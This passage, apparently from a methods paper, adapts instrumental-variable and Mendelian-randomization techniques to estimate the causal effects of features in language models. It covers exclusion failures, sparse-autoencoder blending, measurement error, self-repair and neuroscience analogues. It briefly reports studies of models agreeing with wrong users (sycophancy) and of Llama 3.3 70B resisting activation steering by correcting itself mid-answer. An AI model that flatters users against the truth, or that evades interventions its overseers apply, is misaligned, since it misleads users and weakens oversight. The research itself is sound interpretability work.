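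A perturbation violates exclusion when it affects behaviour through a route that does not start at formal tone. Movement in later features is not by itself a violation, because formal tone has to act through something. A more relevant finding is that, in GPT-2, features whose writing directions lay close to those of other features tended to disturb more later features (a rank correlation of 0.47). This fits the bias formula, because overlap with unlisted features creates the bias. Duan could also use such statistics to pick cleaner features in advance. In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean had 13% less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, and in Llama they had 26% less. But the best predictor differed between models, and the gain in Gemma 2 2B was very small.

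Steering audits measure how much of an effect depends on the chosen direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They compared it with 960 other directions, all scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. These included 320 isotropic random directions, whose cosines with the steering vector were typically about 0.014. On average, the random directions still produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, and one in twenty produced more than 55%. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer.

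The average for random directions is surprising. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, so their effects would cancel if the response were linear. Most likely, disturbing the activation moves the score the same way whatever the direction. As with squared terms, symmetric random draws keep this from biasing the regression. But an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide whether to add one fixed vector, then uses the ratio, will attribute the whole response to whichever feature the vector moved. Comparing runs at $+z$ and $-z$ removes the part of the response that doesn't depend on direction. In the audit, the steering vector raised the score by 4.23 and its reverse lowered it by 3.90, so most of that vector's effect depended on its direction.

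### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ is inexact, so an experimenter could list every entry of the SAE and still miss part of the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the remainder, $h - \hat h$, into linear and nonlinear parts and finds that much of it is predictable from the activation, so it is not just noise.

When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the reconstruction errors of ordinary SAEs, its next-word predictions changed about as much as they did for random directions with realistic correlations. But SAE reconstructions seem to lose only a modest amount of information. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moving an activation towards another real activation had almost the same effect as moving it towards the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation,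 though the sharp rise in response came slightly later for the reconstruction.

A simple way to close this route is to add random numbers to the SAE's feature values instead of adding $z$ to the activation, then decode the result and add back the original remainder unchanged. The perturbation can then act only through entries in the dictionary, including any that the regression leaves out.

### Longer activations and unfamiliar ones

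Before a model turns its final activation into logits, it divides the activation by a number proportional to its length (roughly speaking). Anything that lengthens the activation therefore shrinks every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the effect of editing one component of a model as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

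where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the edit, and $\Delta D$ is the change in what the component contributes directly to the logit. The first term has nothing to do with what the component represents.

Suppose the final activation has length 50 and the hedging score is 4. Adding a vector of length 1 whose cosine with the activation is 0.3 makes the activation about 0.6% longer, which lowers the hedging score by about 0.024. If the vector also raises formal tone by 1, and formal tone's true effect on the score is 0.4, the estimated effect is about 6% too low. The experimenter can include the activation's length in the regression as another exposure.

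Some models also react visibly to activations unlike those in their training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered questions. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself, wrote that it had gone wrong, and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Setting 26 SAE features to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

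A grader who counts hedged claims might well count such a remark as hedging. Formal tone would then appear to cause hedging when the model was actually reacting to the perturbation. Small perturbations should cause this reaction less often, and the experimenter can check for it by reading a sample of replies.

### Later layers that compensate

Language models often compensate for damage to their components, which researchers call *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When this removed a middle attention layer's contribution to the predicted word, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the loss. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some later layers that normally suppress the predicted word did so less.

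Whether this violates exclusion depends on what the later layers respond to. Suppose formal tone raises hedging by 1, and a later layer responds to the extra formality by lowering hedging by 0.7. The instrument estimate is the net effect, 0.3, which correctly predicts what happens when formal tone rises but understates how much formal tone contributes before the correction. If the later layer instead responds to the activation's length, or to an unlisted feature that the perturbation also moved, the correction is part of $r$ and biases the estimate.

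Researchers disagree about how regular self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text and found that compensation varied a great deal from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They doubted that one mechanism could explain it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is a fixed response that is already present before any damage. In four models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons by measured doses. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ left a neuron alone, and $\lambda = -1$ gave it the value it would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They described the contribution of each later component as

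$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where a negative $\gamma$ means that the component works against the neurons.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond $\lambda = -1$ the response levelled off. These results are averages over prompts on one narrow task, so individual tokens may vary a lot. If compensation is roughly linear over the natural range, it becomes part of the gradient, and small perturbations will measure effects net of compensation, while larger ones will give different results.

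The two groups also disagree about how much normalization matters. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to changes in the activation's length, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to such changes. The difference may come from the edits, since replacing a head's output with an unrelated one tends to shorten the activation, while swapping a neuron's value for the one on a matching statement does not necessarily do so.

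Some compensation may not show up in small perturbations. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Deleting the three attention heads that normally supply the name reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. A backup head that does nothing in the intact model contributes nothing to the gradient, and Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish such a head from an irrelevant one. Their method compares the effect of deleting each head before and after deleting the main three. It ranked the backup heads above the others much more reliably than standard scores did, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.67 for the best score computed on the intact model.

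Completely dormant backups may be uncommon, however. In the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test responded in proportion to the dose. An estimate from small perturbations can therefore pick up some of the compensation, but it shouldn't be used to predict the effect of deleting a feature.

### Agreement between surplus instruments

When there are more perturbation components than features, the equations can contradict each other, and a contradiction is evidence against exclusion. In the example with stakes, the three components give

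$$1 = \theta_F + 0.9\,\theta_L, \qquad 0.3 = 0.436\,\theta_L, \qquad 0.4 = 0.$$

The first two equations give estimates of 0.38 and 0.69, which are wrong. The problem is visible in the third, where the component moves neither listed feature but still raises hedging by 0.4.

Geneticists test for such contradictions in summary data with *Cochran's Q*,

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{\left(\hat\Gamma_j - \hat\theta_1\hat\pi_{1j} - \hat\theta_2\hat\pi_{2j}\right)^2}{\operatorname{se}_j^2},$$

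where the bracket holds component $j$'s residual from the summary-data regression and $\operatorname{se}_j$ is the standard error of its effect on the behaviour. This version suits independent components whose effects on the features are known exactly. The *Sargan test* does the same job with individual records. If exclusion holds, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of components minus the number of features. With 10,000 pairs, as above, each standard error is about 0.002, so the third equation alone gives a $Q$ of about 40,000. The 5% threshold is 3.84.

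The test misses any bypass whose effect on behaviour the listed features could also produce. If stakes had the reading direction $(0, 1, 0)$ and an effect of 0.3, the third equation would be $0 = 0$ and $Q$ would be zero. The estimates would still be 0.38 and 0.69.

In a real model the opposite problem is more likely. With 2,304 components and two features, there are 2,302 surplus equations. These are very unlikely to all hold exactly, so with enough runs the test will nearly always reject exclusion. A rejection doesn't show how wrong the estimates are, and neither does the share of the behaviour's variation that the features explain. In the example, the two listed features explain 87% of the variation that isotropic noise causes in hedging, but the attribution is still badly wrong.

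### Agreement across different perturbations

If exclusion holds, the covariance $C$ drops out of the estimator, so experimenters can change $C$ and see whether the estimates move. The choice of change matters a lot. In the example, giving the second component four times the variance leaves the estimates at exactly 0.38 and 0.69, as does any other change that leaves the third component uncorrelated with the first two. Correlating the second and third components does reveal the problem:

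| Correlation between second and third components | Formal tone | Legal subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The perturbations have to correlate directions that move the listed features with directions that don't. Several random covariance matrices would usually do this. But like Cochran's Q, the test cannot detect a bypass that lies entirely within the plane of the two reading directions, because such a bypass produces the same wrong estimate under every $C$. The estimates can also change because the response is curved, so the experimenter should keep the perturbations small and similar in overall size.

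### Outcomes that should not move

A perturbation might raise the hedging score by making the word "may" more likely whether or not it expresses doubt. The experimenter can check for this by looking at sentences in which "may" gives permission, or by measuring hedging with other words, such as "might" and "possibly".

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that a steering vector can favour an answer's letter rather than its meaning. They built vectors from pairs of situations in which the same behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. Averaged over four models, the vectors raised the score of the intended answer relative to the alternative by 4.63. When the researchers relabelled the answers so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the same vectors still favoured the original letters by 3.00,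 but changed the preference between the meanings by −0.33, slightly the wrong way.

Gao and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that lay along directions to which the letters' logits are sensitive. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but carried 96.3% of the letter effect. With a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, however, the vectors mainly followed the meaning rather than the letters, so an experimenter has to check each case.

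Luo and colleagues ran a similar check with 64 facts, testing each once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. In three of the four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong and worsened it when the user was right, as if it made the model contradict users whether or not they were right.

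These checks detect only the routes that someone has thought of. They also need an outcome that the listed features cannot affect. Formal tone, for example, might make "may" more common as a way of giving permission, in which case a change in how often it is used that way would not be evidence against exclusion.

### Holding the measured features still

Geneticists cannot keep a person's cholesterol fixed while changing the variants that affect it. An experimenter with a network can perturb the activation, keep every measured feature at its original value, and see whether the behaviour still changes. For linear readings, this means drawing any random vector $u$ and removing the part that would move the features:

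$$z = u - W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}Wu.$$

When $Wz = 0$, the perturbation leaves the readings unchanged, and hedging changes by $r^\top z$. If hedging changes by more than the noise in the replies, the perturbation must have affected it by a route other than the measured features. Positive and negative changes cancel in the average, so the experimenter should look at how much hedging varies between draws.

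For features at a later layer, the experimenter can add $z$ early in the network, run the network up to that layer, and reset the features to their values from the unperturbed run. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on backup heads. They froze the heads that their method had identified, holding them at their original outputs, and found that deleting the three main heads then did much more damage.

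In the stakes example, only the third component can vary without moving a listed feature, and each unit of it raises hedging by 0.4. The test therefore detects only this part of the bypass, $r = (0, 0.3, 0.4)$. The bias under isotropic noise comes entirely from the 0.3, which lies in the plane of the two reading directions. The test misses this part because any movement within that plane changes at least one of the two readings.

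It still helps to identify what is missing. Suppose the experimenter suspects stakes and records the stakes reading during the hold-fixed runs. Each unit of the third component raises that reading by 0.8 and hedging by 0.4, which implies the correct effect of 0.5 per unit of stakes. If the experimenter then adds stakes to the list and repeats the main analysis, it gives the right answers for all three features.

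Formality could still be responsible for a change in hedging during these runs. The perturbation might affect other information, such as whether the prompt contains contractions, that later layers use to recompute formality. If the reading direction is inaccurate, formality can also change while the reading stays fixed.

### Genetic methods for invalid instruments

Geneticists have long worked with variants that violate exclusion, and they have developed estimators that tolerate some violations. One approach assumes that a variant's bypassing effect is unrelated to its effect on the trait. Yao and colleagues write the slope from regressing the variants' outcome effects $\Gamma$ on their trait effects $\gamma$ as

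$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Gamma,\gamma)}{\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)} = \beta + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,\gamma)}{\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)},$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect and $\pi$ holds the bypassing effects. If $\pi$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated, the last term goes to zero as the number of variants grows. This is the *InSIDE* assumption, short for "instrument strength independent of direct effect". The best-known method that relies on it, *MR-Egger*, also fits an intercept to absorb the average bypass.

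The intercept is of little use in a network. Its value depends on which direction of each variant counts as positive, and geneticists usually choose the direction that raises the trait. With two features, some components raise one and lower the other, so neither direction raises both.

The assumption carries over well to isotropic perturbations, where it means that $r$ is nearly at right angles to the reading directions, so $Wr$ is close to zero. If $r$ had length 0.5 and pointed in a random direction among 2,304 dimensions, its component along any given direction would typically be about 0.01. With a cosine of 0.9 between the two features, each estimated effect would be off by only about 0.02. Dense random perturbations can therefore affect behaviour in thousands of small ways that bypass the features while adding little error to the estimated effects.

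Unlisted features that affect hedging, though, are unlikely to point in random directions. They tend to be related to the listed features, so their directions are likely to overlap with those of the listed features. Even the median cosine of 0.16 between warmth and the other contrastive directions is several times what chance would produce. By the formula above, if an unlisted feature with an effect of 0.5 overlaps with one listed feature by 0.16 more than with the other, the estimated difference between the two listed features' effects will be off by 0.8. InSIDE is therefore implausible for features closely related to those under study, though it is plausible for miscellaneous disturbances.

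A second approach assumes that some instruments are perfectly valid but doesn't require knowing which. With one trait, each variant gives a separate estimate of the effect. The *majority rule* assumes that more than half of the variants are valid, so the median estimate is correct. The weaker *plurality rule* assumes only that the valid variants form the largest group whose estimates agree.

With two features, a single instrument gives an equation relating their effects instead of an estimate of either one. Mei, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments*, treat each equation as a line in a graph with one feature's effect on each axis. Every valid instrument's line passes through the true pair of effects. Their generalized plurality rule requires more lines to pass through that point than through any other.

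An ordinary majority no longer guarantees this. With five instruments, three of them valid, the lines of the two invalid ones might happen to cross on a valid line, and then two points would each lie on three lines. If any two valid instruments are enough to determine both effects, the number of valid ones must exceed

$$\frac{\text{number of relevant instruments} + \text{number of features} - 1}{2}$$

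to guarantee the right answer. That means four out of five here, or 1,153 out of 2,304. Such coincidences should be rare, however. Mei and colleagues prove that if the coefficients come from continuous distributions, three valid instruments are almost always enough for two features.

Mei and colleagues also deal with instruments that are only slightly invalid. Standard selection rules keep an instrument if its estimated bypass is less than some multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors, where $n$ is the sample size, so small violations go undetected and make confidence intervals too narrow. Mei and colleagues add random noise to the equations many times, select a set of instruments each time and combine the resulting intervals. In large samples, the combined interval covers the true effect as often as it should.

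All of this requires some instruments whose bypass is exactly zero. A dense random perturbation almost certainly has none, since $r^\top v$ is zero for a random direction $v$ only by coincidence. In the earlier case, the typical bypass was 0.01 per component. If 10,000 runs give standard errors of 0.01, a cutoff of $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors is about 0.03, and the rule keeps nearly every component. With 1,000,000 runs, the cutoff is about 0.004 and the rule rejects most components, but those it keeps are still invalid because their bypass is small rather than zero.

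Instruments aimed at particular features might come closer to meeting the requirement, although the steering results give little reason to expect them to meet it exactly. For most experiments, it would be better to measure features that are likely to be related to the listed ones and add them to the regression. This also has a drawback, because each related feature added leaves the others with less independent variation and so lowers their conditional strength.

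## Features that are measured wrongly or cause one another

Adding a related feature to the regression helps only if its recorded value measures the feature the experimenter means. If the SAE entry labelled "legal subject matter" also responds to formal tone, the regression estimates the effect of a mixture of the two.

### How sparse autoencoders blend features

Suppose a model has one feature for formal tone and another for legal subject matter, which appears only in formal text. Each feature has size 1 when present, and their writing directions are at right angles. An SAE has two entries but can use only one per text. If its entries match the two features, it misses one of them on every legal text. If the second entry instead points along the sum of the two features, the SAE reconstructs every text exactly, so training favours this dictionary. An interpreter would probably label the second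 entry "legal subject matter", although half of it is formal tone.

*Sparse but Wrong* proves a version of this for two features and then tests it on larger sets of artificial data. One test used five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an average of two active entries recovered all five features exactly. With an average of 1.8, the entries for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature but none of the other three, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was −0.4, they absorbed a negative amount of the first feature, and when it was zero, the features did not mix.

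In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were present on average. An SAE with 5 active entries mixed features in every entry, while one with 18 also mixed features but got many entries right. At 5 active entries, the trained SAE had a squared reconstruction error of 2.73 and a dictionary of the true features had 4.88, so choosing by lower error would select the wrong one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) similarly reports that stronger correlation between features raises the share of variance that SAEs explain but slightly lowers their accuracy at detecting the features.

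Nobody knows the right number of active entries for a language model. SAEs with 32,768 entries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B detected concepts best with around 200 active, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active. One sign that too few entries can be active is a sharp rise in the average absolute cosine similarity between the entries' writing directions.

An SAE with too few entries in total also blends features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a single-entry SAE on two features. The entry matched the first feature when the two occurred independently, but when the second occurred only alongside the first, the entry contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. A wider SAE can have a different problem, *feature absorption*, in which a general entry switches off when a more specific one is active. For example, an entry for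 legal subject matter might stay at zero on texts about contracts.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same blending in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 entries to existing SAEs and continuing to train them. If the old entries contained parts of the features that the new entries represent, they should shift along the new directions. The old entries did shift this way, most strongly in narrow SAEs and to some extent even in SAEs with 65,536 entries.

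Features can be measured wrongly even when they are uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on artificial data with independent features, three of four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### How blending changes the estimated effects

Let $f$ hold the changes in the true features and $\theta$ their effects, so that $\Delta Y = \theta^\top f$. If the experimenter records $Mf$ instead of $f$, and $M$ has an inverse, then

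$$\Delta Y = \theta^\top M^{-1}(Mf),$$

and the estimator returns $\theta^* = (M^{-1})^\top\theta$, which holds the effects of the blends.

For example, suppose formal tone has an effect of 1 on hedging and legal subject matter has none, and each SAE entry contains 0.3 of the other feature:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^* = \frac{1}{0.91}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.3\\ -0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.10\\ -0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

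Legal subject matter now appears to reduce hedging. When it rises by 1, the entry for formal tone rises by 0.3, which would predict more hedging. Only a negative coefficient on the legal entry can cancel that increase. If the features were negatively correlated and the entries contained −0.3 of each other, the spurious effect would be +0.33.

Measurement error in one feature can also affect the estimate for another feature that the experimenter measures perfectly. Suppose the entry for formal tone contains 0.3 of legal subject matter, but the entry for legal subject matter is accurate. The estimate for formal tone is then correct at 1, while the estimate for legal subject matter is −0.3 instead of 0.

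The checks for exclusion can't detect this blending. The two blends contain the same information as the two true features, so if the perturbations affect hedging only through the true features, they also affect it only through the blends. The surplus equations therefore agree, and the estimates don't change with the covariance of the perturbations. Someone who knew $M$ could recover the true effects by multiplying the estimates by $M^\top$. An experimenter might estimate $M$ by rewriting prompts to change one concept at a time and recording how both entries respond, provided each rewrite changes only that concept.

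A narrow SAE may have no entry for legal subject matter. Suppose its entry for formal tone measures formal tone plus 0.25 times legal subject matter, and only legal subject matter affects hedging, by 1 per unit. If the perturbations are isotropic and the reading directions are orthogonal and equal in length, the estimated effect of formal tone is 0.25/1.0625, or about 0.24, although formal tone has no effect. Exclusion does fail here, because legal subject matter also affects hedging without passing through the listed entry, as the unreconstructed part of an activation can. The earlier checks could therefore reveal the problem.

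### Random errors in measurement

A linear reading of an activation has no random error, but a person's rating of how formal a reply sounds does. These errors average out in the estimated response to each perturbation, so they make it less precise but don't bias it. Bias arises when the second regression treats these first-stage estimates as exact.

Zhu, Burgess and Grant (2022), in *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures*, derive its size for two exposures. In the notation used here, with many independent perturbation components, the error in the estimated effect of formal tone approaches

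$$-\frac{\lambda_F\,\theta_F - \lambda_L\,\rho\,(s_L/s_F)\,\theta_L}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_L$ are the shares of the variation in the measured responses that come from noise, $s_F$ and $s_L$ are the standard deviations of those responses, and $\rho$ is their correlation. Swapping the labels gives the error for legal subject matter.

The error in the estimates depends on which feature is noisy. In the earlier example, the two features' true responses have a cosine of 0.9, formal tone has an effect of 0.4, and legal subject matter has none. If noise adds 10% to the average squared response of formal tone alone, the estimates are 0.26 for formal tone and 0.12 for legal subject matter. If the same noise affects only the measurement of legal subject matter, the estimates are correct.

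In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, only one of two correlated exposures affected the outcome. Adding noise with about three times that exposure's variance raised the false-positive rate for the other from 5.5% to 20.7%. A maximum-likelihood method that allowed for errors in the responses lowered it to 3.5%. In real data on heart disease, the same correction reduced the estimated effect of body mass index from 0.125 to 0.035. It raised the estimate for waist-to-hip ratio, which is harder to measure, from 0.564 to 0.762.

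Collecting more runs, or more ratings per reply, reduces the bias from random noise, and a low conditional F-statistic is a sign of that bias. Neither the extra data nor the F-statistic helps with blending.

### Testing SAE entries against known features

Researchers often judge SAEs on artificial data by the cosine between a true feature's direction and the closest entry's writing direction. This measure is unreliable when features overlap because, as *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) points out, one learned direction can then resemble several true ones.

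Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether the closest entries also behave like the features. The test used a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, then ran two interventions on each matched entry:

- For ablation, Bal presented one feature alone, set its entry to zero, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. This ratio is the entry's *specificity*.
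- For steering, Bal switched the entry on while the feature was absent and computed a similar ratio.

In the first run, the median ablation specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and zero for the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries never activated when their feature was present. The abstract describes these as having passed the usual cosine threshold of 0.90, but the paper identifies only one that did.

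A second run, with stricter control of the computation, gave a milder result:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of those, entry never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

All five inactive matches had the same cause. The network stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had a single entry for that line. Because ReLU removes negative values, the entry responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other, even where the cosine was 0.9998. Pushing the entry in the reverse direction still moved the missed feature, with specificities of 143 to 310. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that an entry's value measures the feature, and the instrument method depends on that value.

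The audit does not test blending caused by correlation, because the features occurred independently and Bal tested them one at a time. The second run used only one training run per SAE. On a public SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched entries was never active. The median ablation specificity was just 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. One entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Before using an entry as an exposure, an experimenter should at least check that it is active on texts that show the concept, which takes one pass through the model.

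### When one feature causes another

Even perfectly measured features can give a misleading answer if one causes the other. Features in one layer routinely affect those in the next. Li found that, in the public SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, reducing a single feature by a tenth changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 19–25% of cases.

Suppose the experimenter reads formal tone at layer 5 and legal subject matter at layer 15, and the model partly infers a legal subject from the formal tone. Each unit of formal tone raises the later legal reading by $\alpha = 0.8$, each unit of that reading raises hedging by 0.5, and formal tone has no other effect. The *total effect* of formal tone is

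$$\theta_F + \alpha\,\theta_L = 0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

A joint regression on the two features estimates their *direct effects*, which are 0 for formal tone and 0.5 for legal subject matter. Both estimates are correct, but formal tone still matters, because raising it at layer 5 raises hedging by 0.4 per unit.

The same thing happens in genetics. *Use of genetic variation to separate the effects* (Richardson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) found that being one size category larger at age 10 multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 1.49. Including adult body size in the analysis reduced this odds ratio to 1.02 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.22). Large children seem to be at risk mainly because they tend to become large adults. For breast cancer, by contrast, being larger in childhood had a direct protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.59.

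To estimate the total effect of formal tone, the experimenter should leave the layer-15 reading out of the regression but keep the other relevant features at layer 5, including any early reading of legal subject matter. Without those layer-5 features, the estimate for formal tone would include their effects. Similarly, when one trait acted through another, Sanderson and colleagues recovered the first trait's total effect only by using variants that were valid instruments for that trait alone.

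The experimenter can estimate the direct effect only if the perturbations also move the later feature by some route other than formal tone. Otherwise the later feature's response is always 0.8 times that of formal tone, and the two are collinear. The experimenter can add a second random perturbation at layer 15, aimed at the legal reading, and record it as another instrument. This perturbation cannot change what the network computed at layer 5.

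Richardson and colleagues tested their method on the age at which a girl's periods start. Adult body size cannot affect that age, so the method should find that it has no direct effect. An experimenter can run the same check on a model by using a quantity computed at layer 10 as the outcome, which a layer-15 feature cannot affect because it is computed later. If the experimenter adds noise only at layer 5, the joint regression should give the layer-15 reading no effect, as long as the layer-5 features account for everything the perturbation does to the outcome.

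The total effect is the one to report for readers who want to know what happens when formal tone changes and the rest of the network responds normally, while the direct effect is for those who want to know whether formal tone would still matter if the later legal reading stayed fixed. The direct effect depends on which features are in the regression, so the report should list those features and their layers.

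Measurement errors can make a direct effect look larger than it is. Zhu and colleagues estimated the share of education's effect on heart disease that runs through body mass index, smoking and blood pressure. Their estimate rose from 55% to 66% when they allowed for errors in the genetic associations. Similarly, a small direct effect of formal tone could appear only because the experimenter measured the later feature badly.

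Direct and indirect effects also may not add up to the total effect when the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose the model hedges only when a text is both formal and legal, so that the hedging score is $F \times L$. Suppose also that raising $F$ from 0 to 1 raises $L$ from 0 to 1. The score then rises by 1, but raising either feature while the other stays at 0 has no effect, so the whole increase is due to the *interaction* between them.

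*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on other prompts. In GPT-2 medium, on a task of choosing the right name, rankings of the heads by indirect effect with and without the interaction had a rank correlation as low as 0.15. The paper also proves that, for a smooth output, the interaction is at most proportional to the product of the two changes involved. Halving the perturbation therefore cuts the interaction to about a quarter but the direct and indirect effects only to half. The simple sum is a good approximation when perturbations are small, but when they are large the experimenter should state the value at which the later feature was held.

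### When two labels name one variable

If "formal tone" and "official style" are two names for the same direction in the activation, every perturbation changes both readings by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (2023) lists the absence of perfect collinearity among the conditions for estimating separate effects. No choice of perturbations can meet that condition here.

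Two features with a cosine of 0.99 are different, because some perturbation moves them apart and enough runs can measure its effect. If formal tone and official style are a single variable, neither can change in this network while the other stays fixed, so the question of which one causes the hedging has no answer.

Estimated directions are never exactly identical, so the regression may still return two separate effects. If an experimenter estimates "formal tone" from one set of texts and "official style" from another, sampling error alone could make the two directions differ, as with the repeated estimates of contrastive directions. A perturbation along that difference would then measure nothing about either label.

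The experimenter can check whether the model distinguishes two labels, such as formal tone and official style, by estimating each label's direction twice, from separate texts. If the directions for the two labels are no further apart than two estimates for the same label, there is no evidence that the model does. Readers may still notice a difference, and another model might represent one, but for this model the experimenter can report only a joint effect.

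## The closest experiments on brains and artificial networks

No published study seems to have used random perturbations as instruments for several features of an artificial network at once, with pruning or principal components to handle correlated perturbations. But researchers have tried most parts of this procedure separately. The closest work is in neuroscience, where stimulating one neuron without its neighbours is about as hard as changing one feature without changing the features correlated with it.

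### Light that excites many neurons at once

Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light, so a pulse from an optical fibre can make them fire, but the pulse is hard to confine. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, calculate that light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the fibre, while the number of neurons at that distance grows with its square. Because a neuron's response grows only about logarithmically with intensity, the light causes more total activation 500 micrometres from the fibre than at 100.

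Their simplest simulation has three neurons. Light excites A and B, but only B drives C. All three tend to fire after a pulse of light, so A also appears to drive C. The pulse is not a valid instrument for A's effect on C because it also affects C through B. Similarly, a vector that raises formal tone may affect hedging through legal subject matter.

Their solution is an instrument that affects A alone. A neuron that has just fired is *refractory*, meaning that for a few milliseconds no stimulus can make it fire again. On some trials A happens to fire just before the pulse and so misses it. Let $X$ record whether A fires during the pulse and $Y$ whether C fires just afterwards. The estimated effect is

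$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[Y \mid \text{A ready}] - E[Y \mid \text{A refractory}]}{E[X \mid \text{A ready}] - E[X \mid \text{A refractory}]}.$$

For example, suppose A fires on half the pulses when it is ready and never when it is refractory. If C fires after 10% of pulses when A is ready and 6% when A is refractory, the estimate is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. B responds to the light in both groups, so its contribution cancels, provided that A's refractory state is unrelated to B's activity.

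That condition is doubtful in a brain. During a burst of activity across the network, A is more likely to have just fired and C is more likely to fire anyway. Lepperød and colleagues therefore make the same comparison one two-millisecond window earlier and subtract the result, a technique called *difference in differences*. In the three-neuron network, ordinary regression and cross-correlation (which measures how often one neuron fires shortly after another) both wrongly indicated that A drives C. The instrument alone gave a slightly negative estimate of the effect, and the correction brought it to about zero.

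They then simulated 480 larger networks, varying the number of neurons and the strength of the stimulation and connections, and compared each estimate with the known effect. For excitatory connections, the corrected instrument had smaller errors than every alternative. Its errors still grew as the neurons' activity became more collinear. It also needed about a million pulses to converge, which would take about 14 hours at the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds.

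For inhibitory connections, ordinary regression with the same correction did better than the instrument. An inhibitory neuron can only prevent a spike when its target is about to fire, which it usually isn't. Similarly, a perturbation cannot lower an SAE feature that ReLU already holds at zero.

Cross-correlation, one of the alternatives, also shows how an error score can mislead. Its average error fell as the simulated neurons received stronger shared input, because its estimates were shrinking towards zero. It was still worse than the instrument at telling connected pairs from unconnected ones.

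This work has a first stage and a reduced form, but it estimates one neuron's effect at a time, and its instrument arises naturally instead of being assigned at random. An experimenter could improve on this in an artificial network by applying a fixed steering vector and tossing a coin to decide whether to hold formal tone at its original value. The edit that holds tone fixed would have to leave legal subject matter unchanged, so it would need to lie along a contrast between the two features.

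### Lasers as instruments in a simulated fly brain

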